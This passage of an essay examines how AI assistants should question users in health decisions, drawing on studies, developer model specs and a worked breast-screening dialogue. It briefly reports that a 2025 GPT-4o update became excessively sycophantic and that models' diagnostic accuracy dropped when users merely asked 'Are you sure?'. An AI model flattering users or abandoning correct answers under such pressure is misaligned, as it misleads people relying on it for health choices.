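Against premise 3, one could argue that people reveal a good deal without being asked. *Health Inquiry with AI* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations in which 48 people in mainland China acted out health scenarios with a chatbot. When the subject was mental health, people wrote longer messages, expressed more worry and volunteered more about their lives than they did on other subjects. When the subject was embarrassing, such as unexplained bumps, they asked more questions.

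But these results also show why an assistant can't rely on what people volunteer. How much they revealed depended on the subject, so a short message about a rash is poor evidence that the person has nothing else to tell. When the chatbot expressed empathy in words, people wrote replies that were five or six Chinese characters longer, but did not ask significantly more questions or disclose significantly more. The experiment used imaginary situations and did not test whether fuller messages led to better answers. In the Oxford trial, though, people left out important symptoms even with a written case in front of them.

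A different problem for Premise 4 is that people may form a preference only while answering. An assistant might therefore do better to use data about similar people to predict what a person wants. Di Palma and colleagues report that systems for predicting patients' values have shown promising technical performance, but that most remain theoretical or at an early stage, have had little testing in real care, and may rely on data that don't represent the patients.

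Even if assistants could predict people's values better, there would still be reason to ask, because people can correct an answer they gave but not a guess they never saw. Koliou and colleagues argue that AI should not infer values from demographic data or hide value judgments in the order in which it ranks options. An assistant that makes a guess can partly meet this concern by stating it: "I've assumed you'd rather avoid an operation if you can." A person's answer may change later, but the case for asking doesn't depend on the answer being permanent.

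### Acting on the answers without deciding for the person

If a man says that living longer matters most to him and the assistant puts surgery at the top of its answer, he may never read about monitoring. Each such adjustment removes or plays down something he could have used to disagree, and premise 5 is false if he ends up choosing only from what the assistant kept prominent. People who talked to a chatbot about a dilemma shifted their priorities for a while, even when it made no recommendation.

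Clinicians and printed forms influence people too, as the pre-ticked boxes on advance directives did, so an assistant doesn't have to be perfectly neutral to match them. But a stated value should affect only how the assistant compares the options, not whether it mentions them. If the assistant also explains what it has adjusted, the man can ask for the rest. These safeguards are plausible, but nobody has shown that people notice or use such explanations.

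### How an assistant's position differs from a clinician's

| Difference | Clinician | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Has a professional duty to the patient | Follows instructions from its developer, the business that deploys it and the user |
| Knowledge of the person | Has the record and can examine the patient | Has what the user types, uploads or has told it before |
| Number of topics | Often explains the same few decisions | Receives questions about almost anything |
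| Incentive to please | Has professional standards to set against a patient's approval | Comes from a company that needs people to keep using it |
| Privacy | Works under rules of medical confidentiality | Depends on the service and its settings |
| Mistakes | Has colleagues and follow-up visits that may reveal them | May have only the user to notice them |

The difference in duty can affect the content of an answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes instructions from OpenAI, developers who build products on the models, and users, with developers' instructions generally taking priority over users'. Di Palma and colleagues note that a system may favor different outcomes on the same clinical facts depending on whether its prompt takes the perspective of an insurer, a hospital, a clinician or a patient.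 They also cite a 2025 Italian law that leaves medical decisions to professionals, but the law is of limited help to someone who consults an assistant instead.

Teams prepare decision aids in advance, but an assistant covers too many topics for that and has to compose its explanations on the spot. Koliou and colleagues found that models are more reliable when they work from a controlled set of sources on a clearly defined task. The clinical results should therefore carry over best to decisions for which the assistant can use a tested aid.

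Written rules don't remove the incentive to please. In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI prohibits its models from pursuing revenue. For example, if a user with little money is considering a paid plan, the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. But OpenAI also had rules against sycophancy in April 2025, when, according to *SpecEval* (2025), an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic.

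Planned questions also collect more personal information than an ordinary chat might, so people who worry about privacy may not answer them fully. Koliou and colleagues describe a simulated consultation about removing tonsils in which 86% of people found the AI's information clear but only 42% felt reassured about data security. People may also react differently to the same words from a machine. In a randomized British study of an imaginary consent discussion, 59.5% of participants were satisfied when they believed AI had supported it, compared with more than 93% when they believed a junior doctor or surgeon had led the same exchange. The clinical results on satisfaction may therefore carry over less well than those on knowledge.

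A user without a clinician to ask may try to check an answer by challenging the assistant. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test of ten language models in which asking "Are you sure?", with no new information, lowered the accuracy of their diagnoses. To check something important, a user needs a separate source, such as a leaflet, a pharmacist or the medical test report itself.

The best reply to these differences is that an assistant resembles a decision aid more than a clinician. A leaflet has no duty of care and contains no information about its reader, yet leaflets and programs improved users' knowledge in the trials. However, most people who used them had an appointment afterwards. Premise 6 is therefore reasonable for an assistant that helps someone prepare for an appointment, but much more doubtful for one that replaces the appointment.

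### What reviews of AI in shared decision making conclude

There is little direct evidence from AI systems, so arguments about assistants still have to draw on evidence from leaflets. Di Palma and colleagues describe a systematic review of AI in collaborative care planning that found 39 publications up to March 2024. These included trials, studies of predictive models, plans for future studies, interviews and conceptual papers, so the reviewers could not combine them into a single estimate of whether AI helps.

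A second review covered 26 studies of what people think of decision aids that use AI. Patients often called the tools understandable and useful. Clinicians worried about outdated information, omitted risk factors, bias, and too much or too little treatment. Both groups could be right, because a patient can easily tell whether an explanation is clear but not whether it omits a risk factor.

In interviews about a tool that predicts postpartum depression, 18 patients, eight health professionals and eight developers wanted information they could act on, a professional to interpret it, and clearer responsibility for errors and follow-up. Di Palma and colleagues conclude that the evidence justifies cautious interest in AI for shared decision making, but not a general claim that AI improves it. Few of their 21 sources directly measured the quality of the shared decision.

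Koliou and colleagues likewise found the strongest evidence for conventional interactive tools. Research on language models and consent consists mainly of simulations and analyses of documents. In one such study, GPT-4 simplified consent forms from 15 American medical centers, lowering their median reading level from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9, but this does not show that patients understood the forms better. Much of this research used models that are far out of date, so the reviews do not establish what current assistants can do.

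### What developers tell their models about asking

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. A model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, much as Park and colleagues do in their mathematical model. It should usually attempt an answer and state its assumption. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, it should list those in New York and mention that there are other Rochesters. But if someone wants a Valentine's card for her husband, it should ask about tone and shared memories, since a generic card would be of little use. If someone uploads a blurred photo of a pill bottle, it should ask for the name of the medicine instead of guessing ibuprofen.

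OpenAI's 2025 guidance on uncertainty only partly fits the experimental evidence. OpenAI wanted models to mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, influence what the user does, which would cover the van driver's tablets. For uncertain numbers, it recommended words such as "about" and "around", and ranges where appropriate. But in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, "around" conveyed no extra uncertainty, so a model should give the range whenever the uncertainty could change a decision.

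In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version built on five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules and wants models to adapt their style to people's preferences. A model should not take a viewpoint merely to please the user.

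KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on how a model should learn users' preferences. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details on a bill have changed. The model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. These rules fit the evidence that people's information preferences vary with the subject.

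*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new version's warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have made. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Changed bank details are an easy case, but it is harder to know whether to ask a frightened person how much they want to hear.

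Anthropic guides its model Claude with a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. Neither approach guarantees that a model will ask when it should. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Researchers have to examine an assistant's conversations to find out how often it asks and whether it asks about the right things.

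### A worked conversation about breast screening

A woman receives an invitation for a mammogram, an X-ray that screens for breast cancer, and asks an AI assistant, "Do I have to go?" The assistant replies that it is her choice, and that she should see a doctor promptly about any lump or other change instead of waiting for the test. It then asks, "Are you deciding whether to go, or would you like to know what happens on the day?"

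She is deciding whether to accept an invitation to screening. The assistant asks whether she would like the main points, which take a minute to read, or the full figures, and she chooses the main points. It can infer from the invitation that she is in the age range for screening, so it doesn't ask her age. It states one assumption, that she has no unusually high risk, such as from a BRCA1 variant.

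The assistant then gives her the minimum she needs to decide. The figures are invented, and a real assistant would take them from the evidence for her screening program. "If 1,000 women are screened regularly for 20 years, about 5 fewer will die of breast cancer than without screening. About 15 will be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them, and doctors can't tell which women these are. About 150 will have a false alarm, which means more tests but no cancer."

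The assistant then states the most important doubt: "The estimate of 15 women treated unnecessarily is uncertain. The true number could be anywhere from 5 to 25, or one to five for each life saved."

To check her understanding, the assistant asks, "I want to be sure I explained that clearly. How would you tell a friend why some women decide not to go?" She answers that the X-ray can look suspicious when there is no cancer. She has understood false alarms but not the treatment of harmless cancers, so the assistant explains that the second group of women do have cancer, but it would never have caused them trouble. It then asks which would bother her more, missing the chance to find a dangerous cancer early or having treatment she didn't need.

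| Step | Closest evidence | Trial support or extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the purpose | Google's visit-preparation trial, where users chose goals and felt better prepared | Extrapolation, since the trial did not test understanding or isolate this question |
| Offer a choice of depth | Trials that gave people longer or shorter aids | Extrapolation, since people did not choose the length |
| Give the minimum | Trials of decision aids | Trial support for prepared aids, extrapolation for text an assistant composes |
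| State the doubt | Experiments on ranges and trust | Experimental support for keeping trust, extrapolation for better decisions |
| Check understanding | Trials of teach-back in spoken consent | Trial support in clinics, extrapolation to typed conversation |
| Ask what matters to her | Trials of values exercises | Trial support for a small benefit, extrapolation for a single question |

Evidence for each separate step does not show that the steps work together. The assistant asks four questions, and the woman might give up before she reaches the figures. A designer who had to cut one should probably cut the question about depth, because a layered answer makes it unnecessary. The check on her understanding should stay, because it was the only step that revealed her mistake.

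### A request that needs no questions

Suppose the same woman is filling in a form for the clinic and types "180 pounds in kg". The assistant should reply only "81.6 kg". A question about her purpose or how much detail she wants would take longer to read than the answer, and her reply wouldn't change the answer. When a unit is ambiguous, the assistant can state its assumption instead of asking, as in "2 pints is about 1.14 litres, using British pints."
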